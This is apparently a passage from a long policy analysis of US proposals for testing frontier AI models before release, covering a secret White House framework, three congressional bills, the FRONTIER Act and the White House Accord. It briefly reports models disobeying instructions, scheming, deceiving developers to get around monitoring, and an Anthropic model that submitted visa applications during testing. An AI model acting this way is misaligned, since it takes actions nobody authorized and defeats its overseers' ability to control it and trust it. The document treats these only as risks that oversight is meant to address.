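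If the science is immature, the case for secrecy is also weaker, because the testers are likely to make mistakes that outsiders can't catch without seeing the methods. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that an evaluation is supposed to provide a second opinion on a company's safety claims. With a secret process, the public has to trust the government as well as the company. People may suspect that favoritism or political revenge decided the result. Anthropic is an obvious case, because the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March and the two were still fighting in court. Secrecy also affects the companies' own employees, most of whom have no security clearance.

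De Mooy proposes a compromise based on how export controls have worked for decades. The government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds at which its rules applied, so that companies knew their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish a list of abilities, or an amount of computing power, that triggers a review. CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows that a tester can explain its methods and publish scores while keeping some test questions secret.

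By the standard of these examples, the administration has good reasons to hide the test questions and perhaps some of the results. It has given no convincing reason to hide how a company applies, how long a review lasts or how to challenge a decision. Whether to hide a precise threshold is harder to judge, because a developer who knew it could keep a model's measured hacking ability just below it. But secrecy can also harm security. People in the industry warned Semafor that companies may choose not to submit their models if they have not seen the rules.

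Warner and four other Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff, raised similar objections in an August 4 letter to six senior officials, including Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. They argued that unpredictable government action against dangerous models would harm security by pushing customers towards Chinese models, though they did not oppose such action in itself. They claimed that one Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the Anthropic shutdown. One company's share price is weak evidence that customers would switch, since investors may have misjudged what customers would do.

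The senators asked nine questions, published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, about what a company would need to know before relying on the process. They asked what standards the government applies, which officials decide, and how it tells an isolated jailbreak from an ability that creates unacceptable risk. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking and how a company could present evidence or appeal. Another question was what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a company to change a model, particularly if they mention export controls in doing so.

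The senators requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. This would let Congress check the tests without making them public, so keeping them secret from Congress is much harder to defend than keeping them secret from the public.

### Models that have gone through the process

Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The clearest case since August is OpenAI's Astra. Altman said in September that the company had submitted it and that the process had been "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The reviewers' conclusions about the model are not public. That same month, Semafor referred to Astra as already released, so the Astra model that OpenAI held back in late September was apparently a later version.

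Anthropic's models have probably gone through the testing as well. In September, the White House reportedly asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete, which implies that it was reviewing, or expected to review, models from each. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) raises the unanswered question of whether the framework itself restricts sharing with foreign governments.

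The government scrutinized GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before the framework was finished, so these cases are poor evidence of how it works. In each case, the public learned when the government restricted access and when it eased the restrictions, but not what its testers had measured.

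## Bills that would require a federal agency to test models before release

Under the June executive order, developers can still formally decline to submit a model. Three bills in Congress would require them to submit their models. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would send models to the NSA but let the developer decide whether to release them. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, also relies on the NSA, but developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations to release a model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025, is the oldest of the three and would assign testing to the Energy Department.

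### Warner's Secure AI Development Act

Warner announced his bill on July 21, before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in later that day. The bill was part of a package that also dealt with data centers, worker retraining and AI-made sexual images. Neither Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, a preview published before his Senate speech, nor his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda Focused on Responsible Innovation* (2026) mentions OpenAI.

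Warner made a more general case for the bill. In his prepared remarks, he drew on his years overseeing the intelligence agencies and argued that their worst failures often come when they recognize a threat but act only after a crisis. He rejected the moratorium on new data centers that some progressives want, and argued that American leadership in AI depends on sensible rules. He was running for re-election and had made AI a central issue of his campaign.

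The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) defines a frontier model by its capabilities. The term covers any model, or system combining several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" strong performance on tasks that could seriously endanger national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. A small, cheap model would count if it were dangerous enough. The words "could be modified" include models that refuse dangerous requests only because of their training, since someone with the weights can train the refusals away. They also make the definition very broad, because a skilled team can modify almost any capable model and the bill does not specify how much work the modification may take.

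A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST would refine the definition of a frontier model. It would work out how to test which abilities make a model a frontier model, and would revisit those tests periodically. The heads of NIST, CISA and the NSA and the secretaries of Commerce and the Treasury would each choose at least one member. The Commerce secretary would add outside experts, including some who work for AI developers and some who do not. Members would need top secret clearances and would lose their seats if officials barred them from classified material.

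Members could not take part in decisions that would directly and materially benefit their employers. This rule could keep experts from AI companies from helping to set the threshold, because the threshold may determine whether an employer's next model has to go to the NSA. The board would then lose their advice on its most important question unless it interpreted the rule narrowly.

The Commerce Department would have 90 days after the bill became law to set up the board, which would have to meet within 120 days. The bill sets no deadline for the board to finish its tests. The duty to provide access would apply immediately, because the bill gives no later starting date for it. Until the board was ready, developers would have to decide for themselves whether a model was covered, and King & Spalding advises them to be ready to document their reasons.

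### What the NSA would receive

A developer would have to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a covered model at least 21 calendar days before introducing it into interstate or foreign commerce. That access includes the model's weights, along with the configuration files and software needed to run it. The provision's heading refers to "public release", but its text refers to commerce, so selling a model to a few vetted customers would probably trigger the requirement too.

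With access to the weights, the NSA's staff could remove a model's refusals themselves instead of relying on the developer for a version without them. The bill requires the developer to "make available" access but doesn't specify whether the NSA gets a copy of the weights or works on the developer's machines. King & Spalding expects developers to need a secure way to transfer the material. The bill doesn't limit how long the NSA may keep the weights or what else it may do with them, which matters to people who object to giving an intelligence agency this access at all.

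The NSA would not be entitled to the developer's training records or internal test results. If a developer had seen a model disobey its instructions during training, the NSA would have to discover that behavior on its own.

Three weeks is probably enough for a first measurement of a model's hacking ability. CAISI and its British counterpart published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 six days after its release. Explaining why a model behaves badly takes longer. METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents was to last at least eight weeks.

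### The test-bed, the guidance and the registry

The bill would also require the NSA to run a test-bed, a secure environment where outsiders could test frontier models before release. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, and their software suppliers could use it to see how a new model would affect their systems. For example, a water company could let the model attack a copy of its network, then fix the weaknesses the model found. This would give defenders a head start similar to the one the June order offers trusted partners, but through a facility established by law.

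Researchers from private companies, federal agencies and independent organizations could use the test-bed for work on AI security. The NSA could restrict what they published only as needed to protect classified information or companies' proprietary information. That is fairly generous for an intelligence agency, though almost everything about an unreleased model could count as proprietary.

The bill would have the NSA subsidize the work but does not authorize any money for it. Federal agencies would have to pay for their own use. The NSA would also have to use, as much as possible, computing resources provided under President Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Sharing the test-bed among many users within 21 days would be difficult, and each additional user would have to be kept from copying the model or attacking anything outside the test-bed.

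After testing, the NSA would share "relevant guidance" with developers to help them take voluntary steps against security threats. The guidance could cover weaknesses in the model or ways foreign actors might use it to attack infrastructure, design weapons or improve their surveillance. Because the NSA would decide what is relevant, the bill does not clearly require it to tell the developer about every flaw it finds.

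Another part of the bill addresses that problem indirectly. The government already uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a software flaw to the vendor or keep it secret for purposes such as spying. The agencies involved would have 90 days to examine whether this process can handle flaws in AI systems. If they found that it could not, and that reviewing such flaws would be in the public interest, they would have 30 days to create a process for submitting and reviewing them.

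NIST would also keep a registry of frontier models, and developers would have to register each model before it entered commerce. A developer could use the registry to dispute the need to register a model or to attest that it had submitted the model to the test-bed. The registry would give outsiders information they rarely get, since the current framework doesn't require the government or the companies to disclose that a review took place. But the bill would impose daily fines for failing to give the NSA access to a model, not for failing to register it.

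### The weaknesses of Warner's bill

A developer that fails to provide access would be fined at least $100,000 for each day that a model it controls is available without having received the NSA's guidance. NIST, which values its status as a non-regulatory agency, would have the unusual job of deciding whether a violation had occurred. It would then notify the Attorney General, who would enforce the law.

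Before taking enforcement action, the Attorney General would have to notify the developer and allow it seven days to comply by withdrawing the model from commerce and giving the NSA access. A company could therefore release a model without submitting it, wait for the notice, and avoid the fine by complying then, even if customers had already used the model for weeks. Few companies would plan to do this, because suddenly withdrawing a product would be embarrassing and expensive, but the bill makes it less risky to claim that a borderline model is not covered.

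The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall published weights, so it may have no way to comply after a violation. It might also argue that the daily fine does not apply because it no longer controls the published model. The bill does not define "provider", so it is unclear whether the term covers an American company that hosts a model trained by someone else.

Most objections to the core of the bill are about what happens when a developer complies. No provision lets the NSA block or delay a release, and none requires the developer to fix anything. A developer could release a model on schedule even if the NSA found that the model could shut down a power grid. If the NSA had not finished testing after 21 days, the developer would not have to wait. King & Spalding also points out that the bill provides no way to resolve disagreements over test results and does not explain how companies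 would take part in a classified review. It describes the result as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing system.

That limited power has advantages. An agency that can't block a product has less opportunity to favor one company over another, a mistaken test result does less damage if it is only advice, and developers have less reason to fight the agency over access. But the bill's value then depends on what happens after a test finds a problem. The company might fix it voluntarily for fear of a disaster or a lawsuit. Officials might also use some other power against the company, as they did in June when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic. The bill neither authorizes nor rules out such a step, so developers could reasonably suspect that the NSA's "voluntary" guidance was a warning.

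### The American AI Security Act

Rep. Josh Gottheimer, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence subcommittee that oversees the NSA, wants the government to have more power than Warner's bill would give it. Gottheimer called the June order a step in the right direction on the day Trump signed it, but complained that its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

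He announced his bill on September 18, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already talking about slowing their work. He denied that the bill was about "stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. He and Lawler introduced it on November 10. A companion bill would keep Chinese-developed open-weight models off government devices.

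According to MeriTalk, the AI bill would have the Commerce Department write regulations for covered models in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a model before first releasing it and before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

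The developer would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. This would fill an important gap in Warner's bill. If the developer's own tests had found a dangerous ability, the NSA could try to reproduce the result instead of having to search for the ability itself. The deployment plans would show whether the company meant to offer the model to everyone or only to vetted customers, which affects how serious the finding is. How much the NSA learned would depend on whether "information" meant complete records or the company's own summary.

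A review would last 30 days, and the NSA could extend it once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but it could deploy the model if the government did not finish the review on time.

In effect this is a licensing system with a deadline, and the June order disclaims any such system. The most obvious objection is that intelligence officials would decide which commercial products Americans can buy. They could be too cautious, because they would be blamed for an attack carried out with a model they had cleared, but hardly ever for delaying a useful model by two months. Developers might also have to accept a recommendation they considered technically mistaken. Much would depend on the Commerce Department's regulations, including whether they gave companies a quick way to challenge the NSA.

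The delay is a bigger problem when models are updated often. Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in June and had released Mythos 5.1 by September. If the newer model counted as a substantial modification, a 60-day review would have taken up most of the time between the two. Companies could prepare the next model during the review, but improvements to a model's safeguards might also be delayed. A faster process for urgent safety fixes would reduce this problem.

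The deadline in Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would protect developers from an agency that doesn't answer. When officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June, no law limited how long the company might have to wait.

The same protection weakens the review. The NSA would be most likely to miss its deadline on the most capable or unusual models, because these are likely to take the longest to test. An understaffed agency might therefore let dangerous models through simply by running out of time. It could prevent this by issuing hurried recommendations on the last day, but these would be harder to trust. Congress could reduce the risk by funding enough testers, or by allowing a longer extension when the NSA has already found evidence of danger.

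Gottheimer argues that the government should do this testing itself because private testing organizations lack the capacity and the security clearances. At an event on November 17, he said these organizations can help developers but cannot replace government reviews.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Before the incidents of 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, already wanted mandatory testing. Hawley argued in 2025 that the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported" and that Congress should protect national security, civil liberties and workers. Blumenthal accused AI companies of rushing unsafe products to market.

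Their bill, S. 2938, would create a testing program in the Energy Department within 90 days of becoming law. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the program. Developers of covered models would have to take part and, on request, supply code, training data, weights, details of the model's design and other technical material. They could not deploy a covered model or publish its weights unless they complied. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day, ten times the minimum in Warner's bill.

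The bill covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, meaning individual additions and multiplications. Engineers often estimate the training computation C of a language model as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 34 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.4 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just enough for the bill to apply. For designs that use only some of their parameters on each token, N is the number in use.

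A developer can calculate before training starts whether a model will cross such a threshold, whereas under Warner's definition somebody has to test the model to find out whether it is covered. But computation is only a rough guide to danger. If engineers found a way to train the same model with half as many operations, it would fall below the threshold and be just as capable. A smaller model trained for hacking might never reach it. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, which would be slow in a field where training methods change every few months.

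The Energy Department would look for a much wider range of problems than the NSA would under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill. The department's list includes loss of control, "scheming" (a model deceiving people about what it is trying to do), use of a model as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties and economic competition. Some of these are poorly suited to testing before release. Testers can check whether a model will attack a simulated network, but its effect on competition depends on who buys it, what it costs and what rivals offer.

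Testers would have to use methods at least as strong as the jailbreaks they expected in real use. The department would arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations where feasible. Tests could be classified, and developers would receive formal reports on the risks found.

The Energy Department has some advantages as a tester of AI models. It owns some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, its laboratories do classified weapons work, and, unlike the NSA, it does not have the job of breaking into foreign computers. Still, Biometric Update expects industry and civil liberties groups to question why an energy agency should control access to the AI market.

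The department's control over releases is limited. To deploy a model, a developer must comply with the program, which means cooperating and handing over what the department requests, but the model does not need a passing score. The department could slow a release by asking for more material, and a developer that refused would face the fine. If the developer had provided everything and the report was alarming, the main response under the bill would be to inform Congress and help design stronger rules.

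The bill's larger purpose is permanent federal oversight. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for it based on the test results, and update the plan every year. The plan would have to consider licensing, certification and automatic monitoring of the computing power that developers use. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

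One clause goes further and instructs the department to prepare options, including possible nationalization, in case testing shows that artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is likely to emerge. The department would only develop the options, and Congress would still have to act on them. But the clause might well alarm a company that the same bill asks to hand over its code and weights.

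Daniel Ho, who studies AI policy at Stanford University, raised a different objection to relying on tests before release. He considers them important but insufficient, because some risks appear only when people use a model. He also wants the government to collect reports of harm after release. The bill's yearly updates to Congress cover part of this, but the bill does not set up a permanent system for reporting incidents.

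### One model under the three bills

A hypothetical example shows how the bills differ. Suppose one of them has been in force for a while, and a company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the Hawley-Blumenthal threshold. Training ends on April 1, 2027, and employees start using the model. The company plans to sell it to selected customers from June 16 and to the public from June 30, and believes the model is covered under whichever bill applies.

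In this hypothetical case, the company would submit the model on May 26 under either NSA bill. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would have asked for the weights in April. On June 10, the government's testers find that the model can break into the controls of a simulated water utility without human help.

| Date in 2027 | Warner | Gottheimer and Lawler | Hawley and Blumenthal |
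|---|---|---|---|
| April 1 | No access required yet | Probably no access required yet | Energy Department can request material |
| May 26 | Last day to give the NSA access | NSA's 30-day review starts | Testing continues, with no set end |
| June 10 | NSA can advise the company | NSA can recommend fixes | Department can report the risk |
| June 16 | Sales can start, fixed or not | Sales must wait unless the review is over and the fixes are made | Sales can start if the company has cooperated |
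| June 25 | Model already on sale | Review ends, unless the NSA extends it | Model already on sale |
| July 25 | Model on sale to the public | Extension ends; sales can start if the review is unfinished | Model on sale to the public |

The table assumes that the review period in Gottheimer and Lawler's bill starts when the company submits the model. To be sure of selling the model on June 16 even if the NSA used its extension, the company would have to submit it by April 17, barely two weeks after training ended. The model's safeguards would probably be unfinished then, and if the company made large changes afterwards, it might need another review. Waiting until the model was nearly ready would give the NSA a better idea of what customers would get, but would make a delay more likely.

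Warner's timetable hardly affects the company's plans. If the company gives the NSA access by May 26, it can keep its planned date whatever the NSA finds. If it had no earlier customers and planned to start with the public launch on June 30, it could wait until June 9 to give access. In either case, the company could have been using the model internally for weeks before the NSA received it.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets no deadline a fixed number of days before release. The government could therefore get involved earlier than under either NSA bill, but the company can't plan around a set date. The Energy Department might ask for everything in April and finish in May, or send its first request in June.

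Suppose the company starts selling the model on June 16 without giving the government access. Under Warner's bill, an enforcement letter on July 1 would give it until July 8 to withdraw the model and provide access. If it ignored the letter and kept selling through July 31, the minimum fine for the 46 days of sales would be $4.6 million. The Hawley-Blumenthal minimum for the same period would be $46 million. A large developer might regard the smaller fine as a cost of doing business, although neither bill sets a maximum.

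### Where the bills stand

None of the bills has become law. King & Spalding said in July that Warner's bill was unlikely to pass in its original form before the current Congress ended. Warner has since focused on another proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which he introduced with Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. On September 29 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Two days later Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

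Hawley and Blumenthal used the summer's incidents as a new argument for their older bill. In September they asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that the attacks by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, also reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, warned against smothering innovation and signaled that the House would not act before the November elections. Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax. By the end of the month, Republican senators had blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

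Gottheimer and Lawler's bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join if every Democrat voted in favor, and Trump could veto a bill that passed. Hawley and Lawler, both Republicans, have backed two of the bills, which could help win Republican votes. Warner was the only sponsor listed when he introduced the Secure AI Development Act.

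## Independent auditors under the FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord

The bills from Warner, from Gottheimer and Lawler, and from Hawley and Blumenthal would all have federal agencies examine the models. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would leave most of that work to private auditors and have the Commerce Department license the most important ones. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, with two more sponsors from each party. The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September, also relies on outside auditors, but each company chooses its own and no agency supervises them.

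### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The bill began as part of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published on June 4. It would have applied mainly to companies that had trained a frontier model and earned more than $500 million a year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), these companies would have had to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors to check every six months that they were following it. CAISI would have overseen the system with $300 million over three years, about ten times its current budget. In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate how developers build models. The audit rules and the limits on states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

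Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge and the labor federation AFL-CIO criticized its limits on states, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

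A single bill on so many subjects could have gone to up to eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven of the pieces cleared the Science Committee in July. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December.

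Between June and July, the sponsors replaced CAISI as overseer with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and dropped the $300 million and the expiry dates. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) had counted any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures as a critical safety incident. The FRONTIER Act leaves that out but adds cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), a Los Angeles Times columnist nevertheless called the new bill the strongest federal proposal so far.

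### Which companies the bill covers

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold as Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 10^26 computing operations, and counts later rounds of training as well as the first. It groups developers by size, and each group has its own duties plus all those of the groups of smaller developers.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months | Main duties |
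|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish a risk framework; hire a yearly compliance auditor; register with Commerce; summarize the risks of internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

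OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would probably count as very large. A laboratory that spent billions on its models but sold almost nothing would not even count as large, because that requires passing both the revenue test and the spending test. If it never released a model, it would have to report critical safety incidents but would not need an auditor. This gap is odd because internal use is a serious concern elsewhere in the bill.

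The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better training methods made models below 10^26 operations dangerous, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

### Two kinds of audit

A large developer's risk framework would explain how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces the danger, and how it decides whether to release the model or use it internally. Once a year, an outside auditor would check whether the company had followed its framework. If the company had promised to monitor dangerous tests constantly, the auditor could look for the monitoring records. But a company with an undemanding framework could pass this audit easily.

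Very large developers would also need an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their frameworks and practices are good enough. The verifier could demand unredacted records and access to staff and computer systems, and its work would cover models the company uses only internally. The company could impose only narrow security and confidentiality rules, and the verifier would have to disclose any serious limit on its access. Compliance auditors would have similar access, but a company could forbid them to copy documents or take notes.

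The standard that the verifier applies is unusual. Precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large both are. The bill gives no formula, but the simplest reading is

B > p × L,

where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss if it happens. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass, although many people would consider a 1 percent chance of such a disaster intolerable. The test also requires auditors to put a value on a model's benefits, which has little to do with computer security, and they would presumably get many of their figures from the company.

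"Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

The verifier would report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to tell the verifier what it planned to fix, and the verifier would have a week to judge whether that was enough. Within 30 days of the report, the company would have to send the Under Secretary a summary with the verifier's opinion and publish a redacted version of the report.

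A company that missed these deadlines could be fined, but the bill has no clear penalty for one that responds on time and refuses to make the fixes. The Under Secretary's regulations must address "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill the gap. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. If the danger were serious but not imminent, the government could have no obvious way to order a fix, even if it knew exactly what was wrong.

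The schedule is also not tied to model releases. A company could release a model in April without waiting for the verifier's next report in September. The verifier must warn the Under Secretary within seven days of concluding that new abilities have invalidated an earlier favorable finding, and the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time. Both safeguards depend on someone noticing that the new model differs enough to matter.

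### What would reach the Under Secretary

The FRONTIER Act does not entitle any agency to run a developer's model. The Under Secretary would depend on what developers and auditors reported.

| Information | Source | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments of a new model and their results | Every frontier developer | At release or before |
| Report on a critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
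| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, unless both sides agree on another schedule |
| Compliance audit report | Large developers | Yearly, within 30 days of receiving it |
| Verifier's assessment | The verifier | At least every six months |
| Unredacted assessment and supporting material | Very large developers and their verifiers | On request |

The quarterly summary would give the government regular information about unreleased models, which Warner's bill would not, but the company would be summarizing its own assessment. The right to request supporting material may prove more useful, because the Under Secretary could see the evidence behind a verifier's conclusions. However, the verifier might have little to hand over if it had read test transcripts on the company's premises without keeping copies.

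Companies could redact published reports to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but would have to explain the redactions and keep the original text for at least five years. Officials who thought a verifier's public report was too heavily redacted could ask the Under Secretary to review it. The rules for compliance audits are contradictory, because one clause requires the company to send the Under Secretary a redacted report, while another requires an unredacted copy of anything the company redacts before publication. Congress would need to choose between them, since companies are most likely to redact the most revealing parts of an audit.

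State attorneys general could sign up to receive incident reports and verifiers' findings. The public could not get the verifiers' unredacted reports through the Freedom of Information Act. From 2028, Congress would receive a yearly summary of incidents that did not identify the companies.

### Penalties and emergency orders

Most violations, including failing to hire an auditor, refusing a verifier access, and reporting an incident late, would carry a fine of up to $1 million for each day they continued. A large developer operating without registration would pay $10,000 a day, a small amount for a company of that size. The US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could sue to collect the fines.

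The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Normally the company would first have a chance to fix the problem. A provisional order could last 45 days, and the company could ask for a hearing within the first ten days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years. Companies could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but until a final order was issued, they could challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

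The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under this rule, the Commerce Department would have had to put at least a preliminary case in writing before forcing Anthropic's models offline in June, and a jailbreak that helps people find software flaws might not have met the standard. The department could still have claimed another reason, such as keeping technology away from foreigners, and the bill might not have stopped it.

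### The fight over state laws

California's SB 53 sets a 15-day deadline for incident reports and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and Illinois's frontier safety law also requires incident reports. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said federal rules in the June draft would have replaced all three laws, California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of the state's law on labeling AI-made content.

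The FRONTIER Act would override fewer kinds of state law than the draft, but it would do so permanently. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. California could probably keep its rules on training data and labeling, which mostly cover other subjects. States could also still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, which would probably protect the California attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI because it relies on such laws.

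The meaning of "new" could be disputed in court. A state might argue that the word exempts existing laws, but the ban covers enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that the sponsors meant to include existing ones. If they did, the state reporting rules would lapse as soon as the president signed the bill, because the ban has no delayed start. That would leave a gap, since the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the federal reporting system and the first audits would be at least a year away.

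The case for one national rule is that a company should not have to report the same incident under several definitions and deadlines. The bill's 72-hour limit is also stricter than California's 15 days. Opponents can answer that states have already passed laws while Congress has not. Even Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who supports the bill, said in September that he had not seen "a serious AI bill come to the floor yet". A permanent federal ban would keep states from acting if the new rules proved weak or Commerce neglected them.

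By late November Trahan was rewriting the bill, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, so states could still require more. This removes the main objection from the states' defenders, but companies would lose the single set of rules that made the original attractive to them. She would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Her party will control the House from January, but a bill would still need Republican votes in the Senate, which Obernolte's backing would make easier to win.

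### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

The companies committed to four layers of oversight, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They are to monitor their models' abilities and behavior during training and deployment, and make sure that the models do not break into computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. Because monitoring starts during training, the Accord also covers models that a company may never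 release.

The commitments had no deadlines for two months, until the companies met Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on December 3 and agreed on dates. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim to have" their board committees meet by the same date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

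Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired at the end of December would have had a month to study the company before the board committee met, so the committees may well have little from the auditors to discuss at their first reviews. Each company also sets its own minimum standards. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, though the companies promise to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

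The government can find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is not entitled to any of the audit reports and learns what the auditor found only if the company shares it. The task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, could ask for more, but nothing released by early October gave it a role in enforcing the Accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The task force's first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Officials evidently hear about some incidents, although the Accord does not oblige companies to report them.

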